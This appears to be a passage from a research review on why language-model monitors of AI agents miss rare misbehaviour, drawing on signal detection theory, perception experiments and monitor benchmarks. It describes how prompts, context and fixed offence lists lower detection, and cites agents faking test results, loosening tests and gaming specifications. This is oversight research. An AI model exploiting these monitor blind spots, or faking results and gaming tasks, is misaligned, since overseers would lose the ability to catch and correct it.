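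In the table, when earlier cases were shown with their correct outcomes, DeepSeek approved 44% of requests after approved cases and 29% after refused ones. When it saw only the facts of the cases, it was stricter after sound ones, so the outcomes outweighed the effect of the facts. If "approve" stands for "harmless", a monitor might likewise become more lenient after seeing earlier transcripts marked harmless, and more suspicious after seeing the same transcripts unmarked.

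However, most of the past cases in this experiment were near-copies of the new request, which would be unusual among a monitor's transcripts. When Yao and colleagues replaced them with cases written for a different request under the same policy, the effect of the outcomes shrank from 43 points to 9, while the effect of the facts was still 22. The contrast between items may therefore matter more than earlier verdicts in batches of unrelated transcripts. That would fit Llama's tendency to include more papers when most of the batch was irrelevant. In a further test, DeepSeek decided three clear-cut cases itself before the doubtful one. It approved the doubtful case 9 points less often after three approvals than after three refusals, but the confidence interval ran from 27 points less to 5 points more, so the test did not establish an effect in either direction.

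These findings all concern close calls. On requests that were mostly clear-cut for DeepSeek, changing the outcomes of another request's cases moved approval by only 4 points. A monitor's history would probably matter little when an agent openly deletes a database in the transcript, but more when the agent quietly loosens a test.

### Keeping the items fixed

*AMEL* (Sid-Ali, 2026) is the most direct test of how the mix of earlier cases affects judgements of later ones. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered yes or no to whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. They judged each of 63 fixed items alone and then after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers, with "no" as the answer to 10%, 50% or 90% of them.

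Earlier questions changed a model's usual answer in 15% of cases overall and in 29% of cases in the code review. The mix of earlier answers mattered less than their presence. Compared with judging an item alone, a history with 90% "no" answers shifted the probability of another "no" by 11 percentage points, and an evenly mixed history shifted it by 10 points in the same direction. (The paper's scoring formula and its description of the results disagree about which direction that was, so only the sizes are usable.)

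Fifty earlier questions had about the same effect as five. An observer learning the base rate from experience would become more certain of it with each case, so its threshold should keep moving. The models seem to have been responding to the presence of a conversation more than estimating how common each answer was. The shift was about twice as large for items that a model had wavered on when judging them on their own.

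Sid-Ali changed the earlier items and their answers together, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects that Yao and colleagues found. It also measured shifts in answers instead of misses. Only a third of the items involved code, and none contained an agent's misbehaviour.

Xie and Alanwar describe an earlier experiment in which they kept the target comments fixed and varied the comments around them. They placed 144 borderline comments from Chinese moderation data in batches of 16 with either benign or harmful comments. Batching again affected the verdicts of the closed model they had been using and of four of the five open models. The fifth, GLM-4, rarely reached the threshold for flagging anything, although its probabilities changed. This design could test rarity properly if the items were transcripts and the researchers counted misses and false alarms separately.

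A short search in December 2026 found no published experiment that varies the true rate of misbehaviour among transcripts while keeping the target transcripts fixed. Such an experiment could place a transcript containing misbehaviour tenth in a batch of 20. In one version, the other 19 would be harmless, and in another, nine of them would also contain misbehaviour. The other transcripts would need to be similar in length, and the test would need repeating with many targets and several arrangements. Testing harmless transcripts in the same position would also help to distinguish a change in criterion from a change in sensitivity.

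The monitor could give verdicts on all 20 transcripts in one run and only on the tenth in another. In the second run it would have no earlier verdicts to follow, so any difference between the two mixes would have to come from the texts. Even this design could not reproduce the low rates of misbehaviour that most monitors face. One bad transcript in a batch of 20 is a base rate of 5%, and at a rate of one in a thousand, 98% of such batches would contain no misbehaviour.

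## Experiments on expectations learned in training

Training identical models on different mixtures of data would directly test whether a monitor has learned to expect no misbehaviour, but it is expensive. Researchers have mostly given an already trained model a case in which the usual answer is wrong and checked whether it gives that answer anyway. Bruner and Postman tested people in much the same way with trick playing cards.

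### Unlikely sentences and rare words

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve. One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for every message. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, swapped in unexpected words to make less likely versions, and then shuffled those to make very unlikely ones. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the news sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

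Bayes' rule suggests why:

P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer)

An imperfect decoder has several candidates to choose from, and the second factor favours the most ordinary one. The second factor makes no difference to a perfect decoder, because only one answer fits the cipher text. In a further test, the researchers changed one word in each news sentence. One sentence became "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the letters favour "owl" by 10 to 1 but "own" is 1,000 times more likely at the end of that sentence. The combined odds should then be 100 to 1 in favour of "own".

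The single-word test is better evidence for a learned expectation than the drop from 51% to 13%. That drop could partly reflect practice, because a model will have seen more enciphered copies of common words than of rare ones. But a lack of practice should produce assorted mistakes, and in the single-word test the researchers knew in advance to look for one mistake, writing the ordinary sentence instead of the correct one. Both models made that mistake more often than they gave the correct sentence.

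OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024, did much better but showed the same pattern. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that the model decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. It also wrote more reasoning for the unlikely ones. An agent that can run code could avoid the problem by decoding with a program.

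A monitor encounters unlikely text mainly in its input, while its output is often just "true" or "false", both very common words. The effect was weaker for unlikely input than for unlikely output. When GPT-4 had to put sentences into the cipher instead of decoding them, its accuracy was 21% for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones, and GPT-3.5 showed no reliable difference.

More recent models handle rare words in their input well. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) generated 67,000 pairs of sentences from common words and another 67,000 from very rare ones, with one grammatical sentence in each pair. The typical word in the rare set was about 160 times less frequent. A model was correct on a pair if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. This comparison involves no threshold, so a stricter criterion could not have affected the result. All seven base models gave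 much lower probabilities to sentences with rare words, but their accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points from the 76% to 79% they achieved with common words.

The losses were larger when the answer depended on knowing a particular word. A model has to know that "loll" can't take an object to see that "were lugged by the gasman" is grammatical and "were lolled by the gasman" is not. Models still handled agreement between words, as in "this book" and "these books", well even when the words were rare. By analogy, a monitor might follow the structure of an unfamiliar command without knowing that it deletes the backups.

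### Altered logos and animals

Researchers have tested learned expectations most thoroughly by showing pictures to vision-language models, which accept both images and text. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) gave an Adidas-style logo a fourth stripe and dogs a fifth leg, and made similar changes to flags, chess sets and game boards. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal had.

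All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers were the usual number or the well-known answer. Optical illusions, one of the seven kinds of picture, raised that average because their questions were yes-or-no, and the models scored about 51% on them, close to guessing. Average accuracy was 11% on the other six kinds, including 2% on animals' legs.

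The perfect scores on unaltered pictures show that the models could recognise the subjects, but not that they could count. A model that recognises a dog can answer "four" without looking at its legs. The high share of usual answers is also not conclusive evidence that the models relied on expectations, because many of the changes added or removed just one element. A model that misses one of five legs because it perceives images poorly will also answer "four". People working under time limits scored between about 45% and 96%, so some questions were probably hard to answer at a glance.

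Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, to 38%. The usual answer became 41 points less common, so many of the answers that replaced it were also wrong. The models seem to have had a strong expectation and also counted poorly. A plain background also makes legs and stripes easier to pick out, which would help a model that struggles to see detail even if it had no expectation.

Evidence from inside the models points more clearly to expectation. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision encoders, which turn an image into numbers for the language model. The classifier reached 95% accuracy on the leg-counting pictures, so the encoders' output contained the relevant information. Similarly, Laubrock's probes could separate human from AI text when the models' own answers could not.

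On the questions that Vo and colleagues analysed, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell, while the share of usual answers fell throughout. They attribute the drop in accuracy to overthinking. But models may also write more about the questions they find hardest, in which case the length would not be what lowered accuracy. With image tools such as cropping and zooming, o4-mini did better the longer it worked, but it used the tools on only 30% of questions, and its overall accuracy rose by 2 percentage points.

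Vo and colleagues used one kind of picture to test an expectation that the models could not have learned in training. They drew grids of dice or tally marks that followed a regular pattern, then changed one cell and asked what it contained. Accuracy was 22%, and 43% of answers gave the number that the surrounding pattern implied. A long run of regular items can apparently create an expectation within a single input, and a long stretch of routine steps in a transcript might do the same. But they did not check how well the models counted cells that fitted the pattern, so this result is weaker evidence than the others that the errors came from expectation rather than poor counting.

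### Counting legs or recalling them

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) addressed several of these weaknesses in *CounterCount*. They made 554 pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of some part, kept most of the numbers small, and often changed the number by more than one. They tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off in the main test. Average accuracy fell from 92% on the ordinary pictures to 50% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 97%, but got 48% on the altered ones.

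People scored 99% and 98% after seeing each picture for only a few seconds, so the altered parts were clearly visible. The comparison somewhat favours people, because each human answer was the majority vote of 25 viewers.

The wrong answers also suggest that the models relied on expectation. On altered pictures, 77% of the errors were the usual number, compared with the third expected if a model chose at random among the three wrong options. Poor counting still played some part, since accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall in this way, presumably because a model can recall that a spider has eight legs without being able to count them.

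Models overlooked removed parts far more often than added ones. They gave the usual number of parts in 64% to 67% of cases when a part had been removed, and in 22% to 36% when parts had been added.

Alzahrani and colleagues then tried to weaken the expectation. Calling a parrot "this animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the expectation must have come from recognising the parrot in the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4 points, far less than removing backgrounds had in the earlier experiment. Reasoning also added about 4 points in the four open-weight models they tested with it.

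The researchers also increased the weight that 14 open-weight models gave to the relevant parts of the image. This added no new information, but accuracy rose by 3 points. That gain is an upper estimate because the researchers kept the best of 12 settings for each model. The small improvement shows that the models were underusing some of the visual evidence, but it leaves most of the gap unexplained.

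*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with five kinds of picture. GPT-5 answered correctly for 78% of the original pictures and 47% of the altered ones. Since it got more than a fifth of the original pictures wrong, expectation cannot explain all of its errors. Crops and zoomed views helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but did little for several open-weight models or made them worse. The prompts in the main test reminded the models of what is usually true, so the expectation came partly from the prompts.

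### Parts that are no longer there

For *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) erased one familiar part, such as an aeroplane's engines, from each of 118 photographs. They asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible, so the task required no counting. Every model reported the part as present in at least 93% of the original photographs, but the models correctly reported it missing in only 44% to 75% of the edited ones.

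If we treat a missing part as the target, these figures give a miss rate and a false alarm rate, from which we can calculate d′ and c with the usual formulas.

| Model | Missing parts not reported | Present parts reported missing | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 2% | 1.97 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 7% | 1.68 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 25% | 5% | 2.32 | 0.47 |

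Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the most, but by this calculation it was more sensitive than GPT-5.2 and had a stricter criterion. It chose "hard to see" for 40% of the edited photographs, so many of its misses were hedged answers. The difference in sensitivity could easily be chance, because Claude made only two false alarms and GPT-5.2 made eight. But all three values of the criterion, c, are positive, which fits a general reluctance to report that a familiar part is missing.

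The models answered correctly on the original photographs, which makes poor visual recognition a less likely explanation for their errors. It remains possible, because a model that assumes every aeroplane has engines would also get the originals right.

Guo and colleagues next gave the models a simulated object detector's report, which was always that the part had not been found. When the report came before the model's answer, the share of missing parts recognised rose from 44% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 58% to 64% for GPT-5.2, but fell slightly for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The researchers conclude that models resist correction even by a perfect detector.

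The models had reason to doubt the detector's report, however. It gave its result with "low confidence", which was supposed to mean that the part was absent but could equally mean that the detector was unsure. Real detectors also overlook many parts. At its default threshold, the detector OWLv2 found only 47% of the parts in the original photographs and correctly found nothing in 84% of the edited ones. By Bayes' rule, a "not found" report from OWLv2 multiplies the odds that the part is missing by 0.84/0.53, or about 1.6, which would barely change an ideal observer's mind.

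Image tools and extra reasoning did not reliably help either. The tools changed accuracy by about 4 points at most in the three models that had them. One model cropped the picture to the aeroplane's tail, where the horizontal stabiliser was plainly missing, and wrote that the crop must have cut it off. GPT-5.2 recognised 65% of the missing parts with no reasoning and 58% at the highest reasoning setting, a difference that could be chance.

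### Models and people searching the same displays

Visual search experiments allow a closer comparison with human errors. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, asked 1,250 people and three small Google models to find a yellow square or cube among up to 256 items. The conditions that were hard for people were mostly hard for the models too (rank correlation between error rates 0.82). But people took longer and were more accurate when there was no target, whereas the models, which answered without reasoning, often defaulted to a single answer. In the hardest three-dimensional displays, the models missed up to 79% of targets but were almost always right when there was none. In another condition, they tended to report a target whether or not there was one.

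In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) included stronger models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were 98% accurate at detecting a red T among 31 red Ls and black Ts, while GPT-4o was 50% accurate. Half of the displays contained a target and GPT-4o raised almost no false alarms, so it must have missed nearly every target. If only 1% of displays contained a target, the same behaviour would score about 99%. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) also warns that weaker models often answer "false" by default, which inflates their scores on displays without a target.

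Wick used the number of reasoning tokens, the small pieces of text a model writes before answering, as a stand-in for search time. As displays grow, people's search time rises faster when there is no target, because they have to check everything. When the models searched for a red T, their reasoning grew faster when there was a target, which Wick takes as a difference from people. But when every letter was black, GPT-5.5 added 12.5 tokens per item without a target and 3.8 with one, which matches the pattern in people. Opus 4.8 wrote three or four tokens however many letters there were and made no mistakes, so the amount a model writes is a poor guide to how thoroughly it has searched.

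An older experiment found that something unusual can be easier for a model to locate. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) showed models shaded spheres, one of them lit from the opposite direction to the rest. GPT-4o located the odd sphere 73% of the time when it was lit from below and 55% of the time when it was lit from above, as objects normally are. People also found the odd sphere more easily when it was lit from below. This supports the prediction that unusual things stand out over the prediction that expectation hides them.

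None of these search experiments varied how often a target appeared. Wick put a target in half of the displays that tested detection, as did Zhang and colleagues. Burden and colleagues put one in every display, so their models could only get its location wrong. The experiments show that models and people find similar displays difficult, but they don't test whether models miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

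### From altered pictures to transcripts

A missing step in a transcript is the nearest equivalent of an erased engine. An agent may report that all the tests passed when the transcript contains no test run. Tests usually come before such a report, so a monitor that has learned this pattern might assume that they ran. The picture experiments make this a reasonable worry, especially since models overlooked removed parts much more than added ones. They also suggest that longer reasoning and closer inspection may not be enough to correct the error.

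Failures of perception should matter much less in text than in images. A vision encoder can lose a thin fifth leg, whereas a language model receives every character of a command, grouped into tokens. A monitor could still get the wording wrong when it quotes or summarises evidence, because it then has to produce unlikely text. GPT-4 made this kind of error when it wrote "own" instead of "owl".

The expectation is probably weaker too. Almost every dog has four legs, but agents' sessions vary widely, and a faked test result is far less strange than a five-legged dog. Guo and colleagues argue that models accept an absence more easily when it is plausible, such as a toothbrush missing from a bathroom. Gemini 3 Flash scored 86% on an earlier benchmark of errors about images and 70% on theirs, which fits the argument, though the two benchmarks differ in other ways. A five-legged dog is both rare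 and absurd, so the picture experiments cannot show how much rarity alone contributes.

A monitor is also told to look for misbehaviour, while a question about the number of legs gives no hint that anything is wrong. Models asked to find faults don't always tend to report too few. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), models looked for errors without being told how many there were. On average, GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 errors too many and Gemini 3.1 reported 2.8 too few.

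A paired experiment could show whether the effect occurs in transcripts. Researchers could take transcripts in which an agent ran its tests, delete the test run from a copy of each, and ask a monitor whether the tests ran. The monitor's answers on the complete transcripts would give its false alarm rate. The researchers would also need transcripts of an invented procedure, equally long and complicated, with a step deleted in the same way. The monitor could not have learned what to expect from that procedure in training. If it noticed the missing step there but overlooked the missing test run, poor reading would be an unlikely explanation.

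## Experiments on expectations set by the prompt

The prompt can also set a monitor's expectations, since in it the operator says what to look for and sometimes where the material came from. Telling people to watch one thing is often enough to make them miss another, an effect called inattentional blindness.

### A gorilla on the court and in the lung

In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) showed 192 people a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs and asked them to count one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman either carrying an open umbrella or wearing a gorilla suit walked through the game, staying on screen for five seconds. The experimenters then asked increasingly direct questions, ending with whether the viewer had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen. 46% of the viewers had not noticed her. In an earlier version of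 the experiment, people who watched without counting always noticed the woman.

The task affected what people noticed. Those who counted bounced and thrown passes separately noticed the woman less often (45%) than those who kept a single count (64%). The gorilla was black, and 58% of the people watching the team in black noticed it, compared with 27% of those watching the team in white.

Experts miss things in the same way. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) inserted a picture of a gorilla into chest scans and asked radiologists to look for lung nodules, small lumps that can be cancer. According to *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, 20 of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not notice the gorilla. Many of them had looked straight at it. A narrow question can also lead experts to miss real disease. In another study, 11 of 12 eye doctors missed signs of iron poisoning when they were asked whether the patient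 had a melanoma.

People can see something and still fail to report it. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, flashed a cross on a screen and asked people which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial a red line also appeared, and 29% of people said afterwards that they had noticed nothing unusual. When the researchers then said there had been a line and asked which side it was on, 64% of these people chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a larger experiment, even people who were confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance.

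Nartker and colleagues also ran trials with no unexpected object, to measure false alarms. In one experiment, 71% of people reported an object when there was one and 7% did when there was none, which gives a d′ of 2.0 and a c of 0.45. People were therefore biased towards saying they had noticed nothing. Each person faced only one surprise, so the calculation pools everyone's answers as if they came from a single observer. A mixture of people who saw the object clearly and people who missed it completely could produce the same criterion. Still, the correct guesses show that some of the people who denied noticing the line had perceived something about it.

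### A nodule and a collapsed lung

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tried a similar test on language models. Shin wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans by pairing each of eight nodules with each of eight other dangerous findings, such as a collapsed lung with pressure building around it. In June 2026, Shin gave four models each description under each of three instructions. The open instruction was to report all clinically significant findings, the focused one was to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the strict one was to report the nodule and mention nothing else. The table shows how often the models mentioned the other finding.

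| Model | Open | Focused | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

The focused instruction matters most because it is an ordinary request and does not forbid anything. The models understood it, since they completed the nodule work-up in 91% of cases. The effect was weaker in 36 descriptions of driving, where Shin asked for the status of the vehicle ahead and the description included a hazard the request did not mention, such as a child entering the road. The models mentioned the hazard in 58% to 97% of responses to the focused instruction. Shin's explanation is that a child in the road is more striking than an abnormality in a scan. The driving request was also less demanding, which could also have weakened the effect.

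The length of the answer also seems to matter. When Shin asked a single question about the nodule, responses averaged 189 characters and mentions of the dangerous finding fell almost to zero. With three questions, responses averaged 1,046 characters and Haiku 4.5 mentioned the finding 88% of the time. The OpenAI models never mentioned it, however many questions Shin asked.

Part of the drop in the main test may come from the scoring. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Haiku 4.5, which were also among the models under test. They read only the first 1,500 characters of each response to decide whether it mentioned the finding, so a later warning would have counted as an omission. Three weeks later, Shin repeated the focused test with the judges reading full responses. The two OpenAI models then mentioned the finding in 19% to 20% of cases, still far below 100%. The judges agreed closely with each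 other, and Shin spot-checked their judgements, but no radiologist did.

Shin also gave 24 of the descriptions to three stronger models. GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction, but so many of its responses were empty that only nine focused comparisons remained. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, and wrote in one report that it could not "ethically ignore" the finding, even though the request was only about the nodule. It still warned of the finding in 96% of cases when Shin forbade mentioning anything but the nodule and said that doing so would count as failure.

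The omission is therefore not a fixed limit of language models. Shin suspects that developers differ in how they train models to weigh obedience against safety warnings, but did not test this. GPT-4o was released in 2024 and GPT-5 in 2025, so their results may not hold for their successors.

A test with images was closer to the original gorilla experiment. Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to 12 chest images and asked the four models from the main test either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything, "including anything unexpected or artificial". GPT-4o reported the star in 96% of cases when describing and in none when counting. Sonnet 4.6 reported it in 88% of cases when describing and 54% when counting. The request for a description hinted that the image might contain something unexpected, so this comparison is less well controlled than the one with texts.

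To measure false alarms, Shin ran 11 of the images without an added object. Sonnet 4.6 claimed to see an added object in two of them when describing and in none when counting. With results for the star and the disc pooled, its sensitivity (d′) is about 2.1 when describing and 2.0 when counting, while its response bias (c) rises from −0.2 to 0.7. The counting task apparently made the model less ready to mention the object without making it worse at detecting it, though 11 images are too few to be sure.

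### Obeying and overlooking

The models in Shin's experiments may have missed the finding simply because they followed instructions. Shin replies that people miss the gorilla for the same reason, because the experimenter has told them what counts as relevant. On this view, following instructions causes the blindness in both people and models, so it is not a rival explanation. Each model could report the finding from the same text when given the open instruction.

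The reply is convincing about the danger, because a doctor who receives a nodule report that omits a collapsed lung has a problem whatever happened inside the model. It is less convincing about the likeness to people. Simons and Chabris asked their viewers directly about the gorilla, and only one person who had denied seeing anything unusual changed that answer under further questions. Shin never asked the models a follow-up question, and GPT-4o might have reported the collapsed lung immediately if asked. The results under the strict instruction are the weakest evidence, because leaving out other findings when told to mention nothing else shows only that the model followed the instruction.

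Shin's experiment therefore shows a failure to report, not a failure to notice. This difference matters in practice for monitors, because a follow-up question can recover something the monitor noticed but left out of its verdict.

### Reassuring and alarming context

A prompt can also create an expectation by describing the item under review. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether pieces of code were safe or contained a security vulnerability. The researchers kept the code the same and changed a sentence or two of accompanying text. This text described the author, the purpose of the review or the result of an earlier automated check, in either a reassuring or an alarming version. The main test used 435 vulnerable pieces of code and 435 harmless counterparts.

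The stated purpose of the review had the most consistent effect. All eight models caught more vulnerabilities with the alarming wording than with the reassuring one, by an average of 25 percentage points when the wording concerned the consequences of the verdict and 20 when it concerned the task. Compared with a neutral prompt, a sentence about the benefits of recognising safe code lowered detection by 25 points, while a warning about the damage from a missed vulnerability made almost no difference. Among the task wordings, a request to identify violations of coding guidelines raised detection by 16 points, and a request to verify compliance lowered it by 4.

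Telling models about the code's author or an earlier check had more varied effects. The five open-weight models caught fewer vulnerabilities in code attributed to a senior security engineer than in the same code attributed to a new junior developer. GPT-5.2 caught slightly more when the code was attributed to the senior engineer. It also flagged less code after reading that an earlier check had found a vulnerability. The author's seniority barely changed how many vulnerabilities Sonnet 4.6 caught, because opposite effects nearly cancelled out. It caught 12 vulnerabilities only when the code was attributed to the junior developer and 15 only when the same code was attributed to the senior engineer.

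Across 48 comparisons, whenever a change in context raised the hit rate, the false alarm rate rose by nearly the same amount, about 0.99 percentage points for each extra point of hits. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that context changes how readily a model flags code, not how well it distinguishes vulnerable code from harmless code.

That conclusion is probably right, but the experiment was a weak test of sensitivity because the models' sensitivity was already low. Only 49% to 55% of their flags were correct on a set where half of the code was vulnerable. A model that catches 80% of vulnerabilities with 55% of its flags correct has a false alarm rate of 65% and a d′ of about 0.4. At that sensitivity, any change of threshold moves hits and false alarms almost equally. The experiment could have detected a large improvement from context and found none, but it could hardly have detected a decline.

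Some hits were also correct only by luck. GPT-5.2 newly flagged nine pieces of vulnerable code when the prompt named the senior engineer as author. Its explanation identified the real flaw in two, was partly right in two and was wrong in five. Most benchmarks would count a flag on a transcript that contains misbehaviour as a success even if the monitor described misbehaviour that did not occur, but a person who checked the alert might dismiss it.

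Shahriar and colleagues regard these shifts as bias, partly because a closer look at harmless code should not produce more false alarms. But an ideal observer would also shift. An earlier finding of a vulnerability raises the odds that the code is vulnerable, and a reminder of the consequences of false alarms changes the best threshold for raising one. Both changes should make hits and false alarms rise or fall together. However, an ideal observer would not become less suspicious after an earlier check had found a problem, as GPT-5.2 did.

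Context affected detection more when a flaw took more reasoning to find. The author's identity moved detection by an average of 17 points for flaws that can be found only by tracing what the program does, and by 9 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern. Close calls were also the easiest to sway in Yao and colleagues' experiment on refunds. Context inside a transcript can matter too, as when the monitors in Deshpande and colleagues' benchmark excused cheating because the user had accepted the work.

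### What prompts change

Two studies from late 2026 measured criterion and sensitivity under different prompts, though neither tested monitors. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each written at three levels of detail. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

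The instructions moved the criterion (c) more than the sensitivity (d′). c averaged 0.55 when the instructions emphasised answering and 0.30 when they emphasised refusing, and all 13 models shifted in that direction. More detailed instructions lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. For a monitor with a d′ of 2.4, moving c from 0.55 to 0.30 would cut misses from 26% to 18% and raise false alarms from 4% to 7%. Laubrock found the same pattern when he stated different base rates for AI-written texts.

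The evidence is thinnest for the models that matter most today. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for each of the ten open-weight models. They also counted any response to an unsafe request other than a refusal as a miss, even a sensible question about the user's purpose. Some of the change in c may therefore reflect models switching between cautious responses, such as refusing and asking a question.

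*Sensitivity or Criterion?* gives models questions that describe a physical situation, such as a very dry room, and ask whether using a certain tool, such as a humidifier, would be wise. A fixed rule determines the right answer, so every model faces the same boundary between yes and no. Of the 21 models whose criterion the researchers could determine, 18 said yes less often than the rule warranted. Nearly all the models they retested with rephrased questions still said yes too rarely.

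Some of this reluctance was only a preference for the word "No". The researchers reversed the question for 16 models, asking for example whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant going ahead. In four models, the preference for "No" accounted for nearly all of the apparent caution. The other 12 remained reluctant. An operator whose monitor answers yes or no could run the same check by asking, in separate runs, whether a transcript contains misbehaviour and whether it is free of misbehaviour.

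The tendency to flag too little does not hold across all monitors. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged too readily as a monitor in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. A model's criterion on the tool questions did not consistently predict its criterion on other tests, and two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model fell on opposite sides of the boundary between flagging too little and flagging too readily. An operator who replaces a monitor with a newer version should therefore measure the threshold again, even if the prompt stays the same.

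A setting can change more than the threshold. Raising the temperature makes a model's output more random. In Cacioli's experiment on factual questions, this shifted the threshold but also raised the area under the curve by 0.07 to 0.15, while the answers became less accurate.

### A fixed list of offences

Giving a monitor a fixed list of offences narrows its task much as Shin's nodule request did, and an answer of only "true" or "false" leaves no room to mention anything else. Lowering the threshold would catch borderline cases of the listed offences but would do little to catch unlisted ones, because the score doesn't measure them.

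The operator's expectations may cause a monitor to miss rare misbehaviour, even if the model has no information about how common misbehaviour is. When people list offences in a prompt, they draw on those they have seen or can imagine, so the rarest kinds are the most likely to be left out, and the monitor may then overlook them.

Monitors will probably still report some unlisted offences to the operator. If models resemble people, they will be more likely to report an offence that is similar to a listed one, just as viewers watching the team in black were more likely to notice the black gorilla. Shin's driving results suggest that blatant offences are also more likely to be reported. Monitors may be more likely to miss an unlisted offence when the transcript also contains a listed one. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* notes that radiologists who find one abnormality can become less likely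 to notice others.

Adding the latest surprise to the list of things to watch for does not stop observers from missing other surprises. In *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, Simons describes a sequel to his video, made in 2010 for viewers who already knew about the gorilla. They watched for it so intently that they overlooked other unexpected events. Drew took a similar lesson from the chest scans, telling Spiegel (2013) that professional searchers' instructions need careful thought because they partly determine what the searchers see.

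An open-ended check is a more promising remedy. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 24 of GPT-4o mini's nodule reports, all of which omitted the dangerous finding, along with the original descriptions. Sonnet was told to flag any critical finding that the report had left out, and it caught all 24. Using a stronger model may have helped, but GPT-4o mini had itself reported nearly all such findings when given the open instruction, so the wider question probably explains most of the improvement.

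On 24 similar descriptions without a second dangerous finding, Sonnet raised three false alerts (12.5%). One was an objection to the follow-up recommended for the nodule, and the other two were about missing routine statements. None was for a made-up emergency. Still, where targets are rare, most alerts would be false at this rate. If 1% of transcripts contained an unlisted offence and an open-ended reviewer performed as Sonnet did, about 7% of its alerts would be real.

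## Benchmarks that count what language-model monitors miss

The designers of a benchmark know which transcripts contain misbehaviour, so they can count how much of it a monitor misses. Their results show that monitors miss a great deal, and that some miss far more in long transcripts. They are weaker evidence about the effect of rarity, because most benchmarks either fix the share of misbehaviour or change it together with the length of the input.

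### Matched pairs of good and bad responses

The 1,505 pairs in AutoMonitor-Bench cover three kinds of misbehaviour. In 586 pairs, the bad response breaks a safety rule or exceeds its permissions, for example by helping with a harmful request or writing insecure code. In 481 pairs, a model gives in to pressure. Yang and colleagues kept these questions only if the model answered correctly on its own and then switched to a wrong answer suggested by a hint. In the other 438, the response exploits a loophole in the task, which researchers call specification gaming. Two reviewers had to agree that the shortcut was deliberate.

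The share of misbehaviour that the 22 models missed ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). If they had differed only in their thresholds, the correlation would have been much closer to −1, so the models must also differ in sensitivity. GLM-4.7 and Grok 4 Fast balanced the two errors comparatively well, and most open-weight models did worse than proprietary ones.

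The table shows four models that had to give only a verdict. Each entry gives the miss rate, then the false alarm rate.

| Model | Safety violations | Giving in to pressure | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% |

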